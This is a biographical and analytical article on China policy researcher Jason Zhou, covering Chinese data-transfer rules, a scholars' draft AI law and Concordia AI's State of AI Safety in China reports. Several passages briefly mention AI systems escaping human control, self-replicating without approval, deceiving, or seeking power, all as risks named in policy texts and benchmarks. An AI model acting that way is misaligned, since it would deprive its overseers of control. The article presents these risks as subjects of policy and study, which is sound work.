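# Jason Zhou of Concordia AI: career and publications

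## Education and work on Chinese data rules, to mid-2023

Jason Zhou is a researcher on Chinese technology policy, known mainly for his work at Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation concerned with AI safety and governance. Before that he advised American companies on China's data and cybersecurity rules. His biography at DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese documents on digital policy, gives his title at Concordia AI as International AI Governance Senior Research Manager, a job that involved promoting international cooperation on AI safety and governance. The biography is undated, and it is unclear whether he still holds the post in late 2026. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad wrote all the signed briefs published between May and October 2026 in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, but this is only weak evidence that he has left.

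Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and is its chief executive. It has offices in Beijing and Singapore, according to the profile *Brian Tse* from GovAI, an AI governance research group of which he is an affiliate. The first issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, gives the organisation's Chinese name as 安远AI and describes it as a social enterprise, roughly a business with a public purpose. It advises on AI safety and governance, supports AI safety researchers in China, and promotes international cooperation. It also says it is independent, with no affiliation to or funding from any government or political group. Tse advises Chinese bodies with official ties, including the national think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology. This is compatible with the statement about funding, but it means that Concordia AI writes about circles to which its founder belongs.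 The forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023) credits the organisation's long report of that October to "Concordia Consulting", an earlier name.

### Education

Zhou holds a master's degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he was a Schwarzman Scholar and wrote a thesis on China-US relations. The Schwarzman programme funds a one-year master's in global affairs. The DigiChina biography does not include his class year, first degree or thesis title.

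The University of Chicago's January 2021 news story *Four UChicago alumni join the 2021 Schwarzman Scholar cohort* probably includes the same Jason Zhou. It lists a Jason Zhou who earned a bachelor's degree in 2018 with a major in public policy, and places him in the programme's sixth class, which had 154 members. Stanford University's *Four scholars with Stanford affiliations win Schwarzman Scholarships* describes a class of the same size that was due to start at Tsinghua in August 2021 and graduate in 2022. A one-year degree begun then would have ended shortly before September 2022, when Zhou's first known article on Chinese data rules came out. The name, programme, subject and timing all fit, but the match remains an inference because the Chicago story predates his later jobs and the DigiChina biography does not mention Chicago.

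If Zhou and the University of Chicago graduate described here are the same person, he came to technology policy from military and diplomatic questions. The graduate wrote his undergraduate thesis on real crises that had grown out of military exercises. He then analysed open-source intelligence and tested uses for new technology tools at the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington. He planned to study the principles behind Chinese foreign policy at Tsinghua and hoped one day to help make foreign policy for the US government. He told the University of Chicago that he believed in spending time in China, understanding Chinese perspectives and using them to inform American policy.

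### At the US-China Business Council

Zhou's next known employer was the US-China Business Council (USCBC), an association of American companies that do business in China. He was a business advisory services manager in its Beijing office and researched China's information and communications technology industry and the country's policies on data security, cybersecurity and privacy. His work may have been similar to that of Jane Yang, a director in the same department in Shanghai, whose team helps more than 270 member companies with public policy, government relations, communications and events, according to her USCBC page.

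The biography gives no dates for the job, but they can be estimated from his signed articles in *China Market Intelligence*, the US-China Business Council's publication for members. His earliest known article, "Cross-Border Data Transfer Security Assessments: What We Know", is dated 7 September 2022 in the council's archive, and the last is from June 2023. Zhou's name is absent from the council's list of articles for late May and June 2022, and Hannah Feldshuh wrote the publication's 15 June 2022 coverage of the debate over "important data". He may have started before his first known article or left some time after the last, but the known record covers about nine months.

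Nearly all of this writing is available only to members. The council has published a few lines of findings from two of the articles, and little more than a title or a sentence of description for the rest. His reasoning and sources are therefore mostly not public, but some of his conclusions are specific enough to check against later events.

Companies had reason to pay for this kind of advice. *Key Trends in China's Data Policies* (2024), by the consultancy The Asia Group, describes Chinese data law as a vague patchwork of rules and definitions that had become a major problem for Chinese and foreign businesses. It attributes the strictness of the rules to national security and the government's wish to control information. It identifies the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet, data transfers and, since 2023, generative AI services, as the central regulator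 in writing and enforcing the rules. All of Zhou's known articles for the council concern rules that the CAC writes or enforces.

### How a data transfer security assessment worked

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, gave companies three main ways to send personal information abroad lawfully. They could pass a security assessment run by the CAC, sign a standard contract with the foreign recipient, or obtain a certification. The assessment was the most demanding, and it was mandatory for companies above certain thresholds. The CAC's rules for it took effect on 1 September 2022, six days before Zhou's first article.

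Under Article 4 of those rules, the Measures for Security Assessment of Cross-Border Data Transfer, a company had to apply if it met any of these conditions:

- It was sending "important data" abroad, in any amount. The measures define this as data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if someone leaked, altered or misused it.
- It was sending any personal information abroad, and it either operated critical information infrastructure (such as power, telecoms or finance networks) or handled the personal information of more than one million people.
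- Since 1 January of the previous year it had sent abroad the personal information of 100,000 people in total, or the sensitive personal information of 10,000. Medical records, biometric data and financial accounts all count as sensitive.

The CAC could also add further cases. An American retailer whose Chinese loyalty scheme had 1.2 million members, for example, would have needed an assessment before sending its head office even one customer's record, because the one-million threshold counts everyone whose data a company handles, however few of the records leave the country. A factory that exported only the salary and health records of its 3,000 employees would have fallen below every threshold and could have used a standard contract or a certification instead. Using a standard contract was not simple at first, because the rules took effect only on 1 June 2023 and the CAC published its filing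 guidance just two days earlier, according to posts on Inside Privacy by Yan Luo, a lawyer who advises companies on Chinese data law. The category of important data was the hardest to apply, because companies had to guess what the state would consider a danger to the economy.

The company first assessed why it was sending the data, how much and how sensitive it was, what could go wrong, and whether its contract obliged the foreign recipient to protect the data. It then filed this assessment, the contract and an application form with the CAC's office in its province or province-level city. That office had five working days to check that the file was complete before sending it to the central CAC, which had seven more to decide whether to accept it. The review itself could take 45 working days, or longer if the case was complicated or the company had to correct its documents. Approval lasted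 two years. A company that disagreed with the result could ask for a second review within 15 working days, and the second result was final.

Companies that were already sending data abroad when the rules arrived had six months to comply, until 1 March 2023. The published time limits for handling an application add up to 57 working days, so a company that filed after early December 2022 could easily have been waiting for an answer on the deadline, even if its application was perfect and the office kept to its schedule. This raised the question of whether such a company had to stop its transfers on 1 March or whether it was enough to have applied.

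The council's staff published an unsigned set of questions and answers on the rules in December 2022, and Zhou updated it under his own name around February 2023. The public summary of that update, Zhou's *New Insights On Cross-Border Data Compliance*, contains the most useful figures in his work for the council. By the end of January, only 95 entities had applied through Beijing or Shanghai. The authorities had announced the first two to pass the central CAC's review in full. The system had processed few applications five months after it opened, and most of the other applicants were presumably still waiting. The council expected many more companies to apply in February.

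Members were most concerned about whether the authorities would act against companies without full approval on 1 March. Zhou thought immediate action was unlikely if a company had applied for approval for "at least a portion" of its data by then. A multinational with dozens of separate data flows could therefore file for the transfers it understood best and sort out the others later, at little risk in Zhou's view.

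The forecast seems to have held up. Lawyers writing in DLA Piper's *Cyberspace Administration of China* posts later recalled that for years the transfer regime had been "long on rules but short on consequences". Companies, including foreign ones, had a fairly long time to understand the requirements and comply before a more recent run of CAC enforcement suggested that this period had ended. The lawyers were describing the regime in general and do not single out companies with applications pending in March 2023, but a wave of penalties that spring would be hard to reconcile with their account.

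The CAC relaxed the rules on 22 March 2024 with new provisions, effective the same day, that exempted many companies from all three transfer procedures. Zhou's account of the assessments therefore describes how the system worked in its first months, and a company planning a transfer today would need newer advice.

### The regulator's capacity to enforce

The risk of missing a deadline depended on the CAC's ability to enforce it. Zhou had addressed that ability earlier, in "How China's Cyberspace Regulators Are Beefing Up Their Enforcement Capacity", dated 5 October 2022. Only the title is public, but the piece came a few weeks after two drafts that explain its timing.

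On 8 September 2022 the CAC published draft rules on how its offices should carry out enforcement. *Cyberspace Administration of China enhances its enforcement power*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, connects the draft with an effort to build a stronger enforcement team, at a time when many observers thought the CAC lacked the resources to police its growing body of rules. Six days later the CAC proposed amendments to the 2016 Cybersecurity Law that would have raised existing penalties and added new ones, to bring it closer to the data security and personal information laws of 2021. A DigiChina analysis concluded that the two drafts together would strengthen the CAC's authority and "nominally constrain" it.

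The title and the early 2023 article together suggest a consistent view, though this is a guess about a text that only members can read. In that view, the CAC was gaining the staff and legal powers to punish companies, but in the short run it had a backlog of applications and little to gain from punishing companies that had applied.

### Cybersecurity reviews and the Micron case

On 31 March 2023 the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. A cybersecurity review examines a product or a company for risks to national security, and the authorities can open one themselves. In a data transfer assessment, by contrast, a company asks for permission to export data, and can usually work out in advance whether it has to ask. The version of the review rules in force since February 2022 covers, among other things, the network products and services that operators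 of critical infrastructure buy, so a supplier can lose customers over a review it didn't apply for.

Zhou responded that spring with an article for members, *How Concerned Should US Companies Be About Chinese Cybersecurity Reviews?* Its public summary does not name Micron, but describes the 31 March case as the first to publicly target a US company. Zhou concluded from earlier cases that a review may take around a year and that penalties vary widely. He judged that US companies in general should have few near-term worries about becoming a target, but that China might use the reviews more often in the coming years if technological relations with the United States kept getting worse.

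The estimate of a year was consistent with the best-known earlier case, the CAC's review of the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi. The CAC opened that review in July 2021, days after Didi listed its shares in New York, and fined the company about 8 billion yuan a little over a year later. Micron's review took only 51 days. On 21 May 2023, the CAC announced that Micron's products had failed the review because they posed serious security problems, and it told operators of critical infrastructure in China to stop buying them.

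The estimate was therefore a poor guide to the timing of the Micron review, which had prompted the article. Zhou wrote "may" and had few precedents, but those precedents were a doubtful basis for an estimate about Micron. If Micron was the first American company to face a public review, the earlier public cases all involved companies from elsewhere, and Didi's concerned a Chinese platform's handling of its users' data. The Micron review concerned whether Chinese infrastructure operators should keep buying a foreign supplier's chips. The CAC could decide that without a long investigation of the company's conduct, and it did not have to calculate a fine because the penalty it chose was an order to customers.

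His advice that most companies had little to fear in the near term is harder to judge, because it was a claim about how likely a review was, and one case that ended badly is little evidence of how many will follow. The advice was surely sound for a company that sold consumer goods or ran restaurants in China. A supplier of chips or servers to Chinese telecoms operators and banks had more at stake than the summary conveys, because after 21 May it knew it could lose a whole class of customers within two months of a first announcement. The full article may have drawn this distinction, but the public summary refers only to US companies "generally".

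### Draft rules for generative AI

Zhou's last known article for the council extended his work to AI. He wrote the June 2023 update on the information and communications technology industry with Lance Yau, a Beijing office colleague who covered the same field. Its summary, on the US-China Business Council's page on Lance Yau, opens with the CAC's draft rules for generative AI services, published on 11 April 2023. The draft would have required providers to counter algorithmic bias, protect personal information and keep their services from spreading content that violates Chinese law.

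The draft applied to services offered to the public in mainland China and did not distinguish between consumer and business products. According to Inside Privacy, the final version of 13 July 2023 dropped several of the April requirements, including those to verify users' real names and to retrain a model within three months so that it would not produce the same illegal content again. Zhou and Yau summarized the draft accurately, but their summary is out of date because the CAC and six other agencies loosened the rules in the final version.

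Much of China's AI regulation was familiar to Zhou, who had spent the year on data transfers. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk on behalf of Concordia AI, Kwan Yee Ng (2024) explained that the CAC had led most of the work on the country's binding AI regulations, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Developers have to register their models, which includes carrying out a safety self-assessment. Companies exporting data in 2022 had likewise begun by assessing themselves and sending the result to the CAC. Ng said regulators had so far used these tools mainly for social stability and data security, but could use them for more extreme risks, such as AI that helps someone develop a biological weapon. Concordia AI was mainly interested in such risks, and before the end of 2023 Zhou was working there and writing about a scholars' draft of a Chinese AI law.

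## Joining Concordia AI and analysing a draft AI law, 2023

Zhou moved from the US-China Business Council to Concordia AI around the middle of 2023. His last known article for the council came out in June, and by 23 August he was a senior research manager at Concordia AI. He appeared with that job title in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum in which five specialists commented on a scholars' draft of a Chinese AI law. DigiChina announced the forum in its newsletter on 23 August, eight days after the draft came out.

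The June article does not establish when Zhou left the council, which could have published it after his departure. He had probably started at Concordia AI before 23 August, because by then he had also helped to edit an English translation of the draft's 73 articles. He was a senior research manager at his first known appearance for Concordia AI. There is no record of a more junior post there, so he may have joined at that level.

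### The translation

A team of legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, released the draft on 15 August 2023 and called it a "model law". Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's research office for cyber and information law, led the team. The State Council, China's cabinet, had announced a few months earlier that it would work towards an AI law, and the scholars wanted to inform that work. Concordia AI described the academy as prominent and influential, but said observers did not generally consider it a key influence on Chinese AI policy. The draft was therefore better evidence of expert opinion than of the government's intentions.

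Concordia AI organised the English version, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), which DigiChina published as a guest translation without checking its accuracy. Zhou edited it with Kwan Yee Ng, a colleague who works on AI governance and later belonged to the writing group of the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Ben Murphy, Rogier Creemers and Hunter Dorwart contributed. Creemers is a scholar of Chinese technology law at Leiden University, and Dorwart, then a lawyer at Bird & Bird, also wrote for the forum. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding recommended the translation in *GPT Medicine Beyond Imagination*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He credited Ng and Zhou with leading the work and called the proposal "remarkably ambitious".

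The term 人工智能安全 can mean either AI safety or AI security, and the editors explained in a note how they translated it in the model law. They wrote "security" where they thought the drafters had cybersecurity, data security or social stability in mind, "safety" where the meaning was closer to AI safety as foreign researchers understand it, and "safety/security" where both seemed intended. The word "safety" in the English version therefore partly reflects the editors' interpretation.

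The English translation otherwise follows the Chinese closely, with small omissions. The editors left out a phrase in Article 25 that lets an applicant match its specialist staff to the level of risk, and the second paragraph of Article 64, on cancelling filings. Neither omission affects Zhou's later argument.

### Permits and filings under the model law

Under the model law, a company would need a government permit to research, develop or provide any AI product or service on a "negative list". Providers of other AI products and services would only have to file some information with the authorities. A new agency, the National AI Office, would take the lead in writing the list, update it periodically, and publish it at least six months before the law took effect.

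Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to train a large language model and offer it to the public as a chatbot. If such models were on the list, the company would need a permit before it began research and development. It would have to be a Chinese legal entity with a Chinese citizen in charge, and have specialists in human supervision and safety, an ethics review system, an emergency plan and "safe and controllable" technical safeguards. It would submit evidence of all this with a security assessment. The office would check the file within ten working days and decide within 45 days of accepting the application, or 55 with an extension.

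The company would have to apply for a permit again whenever a technical improvement or a new group of users changed the model's risks, which could be often for a developer that releases a new version every few months. It would also have to keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and make sure people could take over from the chatbot at any time. Working without a permit could cost it up to 4% of the previous year's revenue.

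If the model were not on the list, the company could train and launch it without prior approval. Within ten working days after the launch, it would have to file its name and contact details, the product's name and uses, the types of algorithm, and its own safety assessment. The authorities would then have 30 working days to issue a filing number if the filing was complete. The company would still have to meet the draft's general requirements, such as testing before release, risk management and an audit at least every two years.

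In both cases, Article 43 would also apply to the company. It covers every developer of a foundation model, which is a model trained on large amounts of data and adaptable to many uses.

### Zhou's reading of the draft

Overall, Zhou judged that the model law attempted a "flexible and pragmatic" approach while also addressing risks from more advanced models. Its main instrument was the negative list, which put the heaviest requirements on the riskiest activities. Zhou saw some resemblance to the European Union's AI Act, which also sets its rules by level of risk. Other parts of the draft that he did not cite also fit the word "flexible". The regulator would list minor offences that go unpunished, companies could try out products in a supervised test scheme, and an offender that repaired its compliance system could escape a penalty.

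Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the model law differently from Zhou. They call it "centralized" and "precautionary", and reserve "flexible" for a rival scholars' draft. The two descriptions are compatible if Zhou was comparing the model law with a system that licenses everything. But it is hard to call the law flexible for the companies on the list, which need a permit from a single national office before they can start research.

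Zhou next discussed how many companies that would be. He argued that the balance between innovation and safety would depend on what regulators put on the list, and that they would find it difficult to choose. This is the strongest part of his analysis, but it also limits his first claim. If the list covered all large language models, the model law would amount to a licensing system for the whole chatbot industry. In August 2023 nobody had written the list, so nobody could know how flexible the law would be.

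Zhou called the draft "hazy" about which capabilities counted as high-risk, and complained that it did not explain how regulators would develop the list or how the list related to the science ministry's existing ethics reviews. This was slightly too harsh, since Article 23 gives two criteria: how important the AI is to economic and social development, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or illegally used it. These criteria are close to the test for "important data" in the data transfer rules, and just as hard for companies to apply. They also do not address systems that cause harm without an attacker or a criminal user, which is the main concern of people worried about losing control of AI.

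Zhou then discussed the clauses on foundation models and human control, which he took as further evidence of "a degree of convergence" between Chinese and international experts, alongside the expert statements that Concordia AI was collecting for its October 2023 report. The evidence is real but weaker than his short entry makes it seem.

He described Article 43 as requiring a yearly "social responsibility report" by an independent body made up mainly of outsiders. In the translation he edited, setting up the body and releasing the report are separate duties. The developer sets up an outside body to supervise its research and development, and releases a social responsibility report every year. The Chinese has the same structure, and the natural reading is that the developer publishes the report itself. Concordia AI made the same slip in its unsigned newsletter analysis. The difference matters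 because outside supervisors could expose a developer's failings, while a developer reporting on itself may produce little more than publicity.

The clause's origin is also a reason not to read much convergence into it. Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law already required large internet platforms to set up an outside supervisory body and publish social responsibility reports on privacy. The drafters seem to have applied this Chinese rule to foundation models. They did single out the same kind of model that worried foreign governments, and Zhou noted that Britain had a task force on it. But Article 43 requires developers to manage risks to national security, the public interest, legal rights and economic order, and the editors chose the word "security" for its risk management system.

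The clauses on human control are better evidence. Article 25 requires permit applicants to have staff trained in human supervision, and Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time while a system runs automatically. Zhou summarised both correctly but did not mention that they apply only to AI on the negative list. A highly autonomous system left off the list would be subject only to the general principle in Article 4 that humans should always be able to supervise and control AI. A takeover rule would also suit driverless taxis as well as a system that might one day escape human control, so we cannot tell from the clause which the drafters had in mind. Concordia AI found another hint in the drafters' accompanying statement, which mentioned the "emergent" properties of models, meaning abilities that appear as models grow and that nobody designed.

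Zhou wrote that the technical and policy implementation of these safeguards "remains to be seen". The draft requires that humans be able to take over, but does not explain how a provider would prove that they could. He added that China's algorithm registry and security reviews already gave regulators strong tools, and that regulators would probably keep adjusting the rules as their priorities changed. He argued that foreign readers therefore needed to understand how Chinese experts and officials saw the risks as well as what the laws contained, and Concordia AI was working to help them do so.

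### Other views in the forum

Mingli Shi agreed that everything depended on the list, and warned that a long, broad or vague one could hold back the technology it was supposed to leave alone. Shi also questioned whether the National AI Office could do its job, which Zhou had not discussed. Shi expected the overlap between regulators, known in Chinese as "nine dragons governing water", to continue unless the law gave the new office real powers and limited those of existing agencies. The warning example was privacy regulation, which several agencies still shared although the Cyberspace Administration of China was legally required to coordinate them. The model law meets half of Shi's demand, since it lets the office make rules, investigate and impose fines but only calls for other departments to "closely cooperate".

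Qiheng Chen welcomed the draft's division of duties between those who develop models and those who sell services built on them. The generative AI rules of July 2023 had treated both as service providers. But Chen objected that the draft made no separate provision for open-source models, which put competitive pressure on the dominant firms and whose developers may be researchers without the money for continuing compliance. The objection is strong because Article 43 requires a foundation model's developer to cut off service to anyone who seriously breaks the law, which a company selling access through its own servers can do but a developer that has published its model for anyone to download cannot. Zhou did not discuss open-source models in his entry, a notable gap given how many Chinese developers release their models this way.

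Johanna Costigan, a writer and editor, drew nearly the opposite lesson from Zhou's about extreme risks. Costigan objected to the open letters of 2023 in which Western business leaders and others called for a pause in AI development or warned of catastrophe. Costigan thought the letters treated AI as a meteor heading for Earth instead of a product that companies had chosen to build, and drew attention away from the harm it was already doing. Costigan praised the model law for its transparency and its concern with the present. Costigan was right about the emphasis, since most of the draft deals with matters such as bias, disclosure, security flaws and consumer complaints. Zhou had claimed only that the draft also showed concern about advanced AI, which Articles 4 and 50 support, so the two disagreed over which part deserved a foreign reader's attention.

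### The forecast of a lengthy process

Zhou opened his entry by calling the model law the first step in a "likely lengthy and complicated process". More than three years later, on 4 November 2026, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no national AI law. Two days later, the legislature's standing committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica. According to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), it also ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization but did not pass an AI law.

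Meanwhile, the academy's team issued version 1.1 of the model law in September 2023 and version 2.0 in April 2024. By then, the drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company. Version 2.0 kept the feature that Zhou had identified as central. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) describes its combination of a negative list and a record-keeping system. A separate group that included the law professors Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun circulated its own draft in March 2024. Open-source models also received more attention. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) covers an updated proposal that would clarify when developers may use copyrighted material to train such models. This clarification would not relieve developers of the compliance costs that concerned Chen.

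The government's language became more urgent in 2026. In March the legislature promised only to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). In its plan of 11 May, the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, repeated that promise and added that narrower laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI would also move faster. None of these statements included a date for the law.

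Zhou's forecast was correct but safe. DigiChina's introduction to the same forum noted that scholars had drafted a personal information law in 2005, that the effort stalled for years, and that little of their text was visible in the law that took effect in 2021. That history casts more doubt on the "first step" half of his sentence, which assumes that the official drafters will build on the model law. They now have several proposals to choose from, including one that scholars at Zhejiang University put forward in October 2026.

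## The State of AI Safety in China reports and later work, 2023 to 2026

Zhou's largest signed work at Concordia AI is *The State of AI Safety in China*, a survey of the whole field. Its closing slides list Zhou as the first author, followed by Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse. Concordia AI published the 107-slide deck on 14 May 2024. It was the second edition in a series that began in October 2023 and continued in 2025 and 2026.

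Zhou's part in the other three editions is unconfirmed. The known credit for the first edition is to the organisation alone. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad signed the announcement of the 2026 edition, but they may not have written the report itself. Only the 2024 findings can safely be attributed to Zhou, and he shares credit for them. According to the acknowledgements, the rest of the staff gave analytical support and outside collaborators helped with the database of research papers, so being listed first does not mean that Zhou counted the papers himself.

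Tse gave copies of the first edition to other participants at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In May 2024, he and Ng discussed the new edition as the guests on a Carnegie Council podcast episode, *The State of AI Safety in China*. Ng also based an October 2024 talk on that edition. Zhou, the first-named author, seems to have left most of the public presentation to them.

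### The 2023 edition

The first *State of AI Safety in China* report came out on 23 October 2023, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, and was about 160 pages long. Its writers knew of no earlier attempt to map the whole subject. The report covers Chinese regulation, diplomacy, technical research, expert opinion, company practice and public attitudes.

*State of AI Safety in China* shared the view in Zhou's forum entry that China already had strong regulatory tools, but added that the country was not yet using them against the risks of the most advanced AI. It also found that the Chinese government clearly preferred to discuss AI under the United Nations, and that at least thirteen Chinese laboratories had published notable safety research in the previous year. Companies were more passive. Many had issued ethics principles since 2018, but these were general, and the tests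 companies reported mostly checked whether a model was truthful and polite, not whether it could help someone build a weapon.

Evidence on public opinion was poor. One survey suggested that both the public and AI scholars in China thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, posed a risk to human existence but wanted to develop it anyway. Concordia AI inferred that both groups thought the risk could be controlled, though people may also support a technology because they expect others to build it first.

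### How the 2024 edition counted research

For the second edition, Zhou, Ng and Tse replaced a broad survey of laboratories with a count of papers. They collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially, and kept only those about "frontier" AI. They defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, such as GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 and anything stronger, plus specialised systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. This definition excluded the older GPT-3. They also left out military AI and most of what English speakers call AI security, such as protecting a model's files from theft.

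They then identified the people directing the research from the last two or three names on each paper, where senior researchers in this field are usually listed. A group counted as "key" if at least one member appeared in those positions on three or more of the papers. Because papers were counted per person, one professor who had supervised three student papers could put a laboratory on the list, while a department with ten professors who had each supervised two would be left off.

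Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month over the latest six months, up from 6 a month over the previous seven. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in ways that benefit people, was the most popular subject. Some of the work addressed concerns similar to those of Western safety researchers. For example, a Tianjin University group had built a test for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models.

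The number of key groups nevertheless fell, from 13 in the first edition to 11. The three authors dropped five groups for having too few relevant papers, merged two Tsinghua University groups whose relevant work Huang Minlie led, and added four new ones. The paper count can show a trend because it applied one rule to both periods, but the number of key groups cannot, because the first edition chose them by a much looser standard. If anything, the comparison reflects badly on the 2023 list, since more than a third of its groups fell short of three relevant papers in a year.

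To judge quality, Zhou and his co-authors checked whether each group had a senior researcher who had won or been shortlisted for a best-paper award at a leading machine-learning conference, or one who appeared in a Stanford University list of the most-cited 2% of scientists in their subfields. Six of the 11 groups met the first criterion, seven met the second, and eight met at least one. They took this as a sign that the groups' future safety work would probably be good.

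This is the weakest inference in the technical section. Researchers could have earned either honour for work unrelated to safety, so a famous computer-vision professor who has just taken up AI safety would score well on both. The citation data also stopped at the end of 2022, and the awards were self-reported. *State of AI Safety in China* acknowledged that such measures are incomplete and slow to change, and advised readers to judge the papers for themselves. The honours do show that established scientists were putting their names to this research, which matters because senior academics in China advise the government.

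The rule about frontier models also excluded many safety papers on smaller models, as the report said. This distorted the comparison between subjects. The report found little Chinese research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but much of that work uses small models because they are easier to take apart. Some of the research was also done outside China, since US-based staff had produced the safety work credited to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Finally, the monthly rates count safety papers without comparing them to the total amount of research. All research on large language models was growing quickly after ChatGPT, so a rise in safety papers doesn't show whether safety was getting a larger share of Chinese researchers' attention.

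The number of papers is also a poor guide to what companies do. Zhou, Ng and Tse examined what Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek had disclosed about new models. They found efforts to make the models follow users' intentions and avoid toxic content, but no testing for more extreme dangers. Ant Group, a financial company, said nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics, but the three could not verify this figure.

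### Policy findings and what became of them

The report's summary described a "growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers". China had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit and issued a joint statement on AI with France. It had also agreed to official talks on AI with the United States, which were due to begin in Geneva on the day the report came out.

Their account of events inside China was less encouraging. Top leaders had not publicly made AI safety a higher priority, and the government had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in six months. A national committee had completed its first security standard for generative AI, which required developers to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, 96% of which had to be compliant. The standard listed deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons as "long-term" risks but set no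 requirements for addressing them. Concordia AI noted in its review of 2024 that a later draft no longer mentioned these risks.

Public money was also scarce. Sixth Tone, a Chinese English-language news site, had reported, based on Concordia AI's work, that the state had not yet made a major investment in safety research. By May 2024 the national science foundation was inviting its first applications for projects on value alignment. The three calls for proposals in the report covered many subjects besides safety. If the foundation divided the money evenly among the subjects, about 5.4 million yuan (some $750,000) would have gone to safety.

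The report also counted unofficial and semi-official dialogues, in which scholars, former officials and sometimes serving officials meet without negotiating for their governments. Since 2022, eight such dialogues between China and Western countries had focused on AI, but only two of them on frontier safety. The United States and China alone had more than 40 dialogues on all subjects. Foreign policy and military experts dominated the AI dialogues, and few scientists, company staff or biosecurity specialists took part. At one of the two frontier safety dialogues, held in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western experts agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people to develop weapons. Zhipu AI's chief executive was among the signatories.

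The claim of convergence has held up only in part. In November 2024, within a year of announcing their talks, the American and Chinese governments agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. But at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement while the United States and Britain did not. By 2026 the American government was calling a new UN scientific panel on AI an overreach. China's preference for the UN, which the 2023 edition had identified, has been a lasting obstacle to agreement with the United States.

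### How serious is China about AI safety?

By May 2024 Concordia AI had briefed more than a dozen organisations on the first edition of *State of AI Safety in China*, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In Paris in February 2025, Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, cited the reports as evidence that Chinese safety research was growing, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It is harder to tell whether this growth means that China takes the risks seriously, but Concordia AI has taken a position on the question.

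*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three senior researchers, draws largely on speeches they gave in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so the speeches are unlikely to have been meant to deceive foreigners. They show that some American sceptics are wrong to doubt that AI risk gets much attention in China. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected nobody there was having a comparable conversation about the risks. The essay is more critical of what followed from the speeches. Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and has urged China to invest as much in managing risks as in progress. The Beijing Academy of AI, which he chairs, has nonetheless produced little safety research, while Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Lab has produced a great deal.

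A better sceptical argument is that Chinese institutions announce safety projects and then neglect them. Jeffrey Ding, who had recommended Concordia AI's first report, revisited three Chinese safety benchmarks in his newsletter ChinAI and found follow-through lacking. The 2024 edition had presented two of them as signs of progress: a test of value alignment from Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, and a benchmark from the AI Industry Alliance, a government-supervised industry body. This is a problem for Zhou's method, which counts a new benchmark as progress on release, whether or not anyone uses it afterwards.

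Company promises have a similar weakness. In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised to fund safety teams and test their models, but the promises were not binding. A state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), asked the firms to report on their progress by March 2025. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network whose leaders include Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, was launched in Paris as a counterpart to other countries' state safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) saw promise in the association but expected it to face substantial obstacles at home. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* sums up the difficulty as an all-star team with limited resources.

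Tse answered the sceptics in a *Time* article headlined "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." He made a similar case in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, which covered China's binding requirements to test models before release and to label AI-generated content. Developers of public chatbots have to give regulators access to a model before launch, and 302 generative AI services had completed registration by the end of 2024. The Communist Party's July 2024 decision to set up oversight systems for AI safety and the inclusion of AI in the national emergency plan in February 2025 also support his case.

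Both sides can accept nearly all of these facts. They disagree mainly about what counts as safety, and the double meaning of 人工智能安全 makes them seem to agree more than they do. If safety includes controlling what a chatbot says about politics, China has some of the world's strictest rules. If it means preventing an AI system from escaping human control or helping to make a pathogen, most Chinese measures up to 2025 were voluntary or had mostly not been put into practice. Tse's best reply is Ng's point that regulators could use their existing tools against these dangers, which is true but doesn't show that they have done so.

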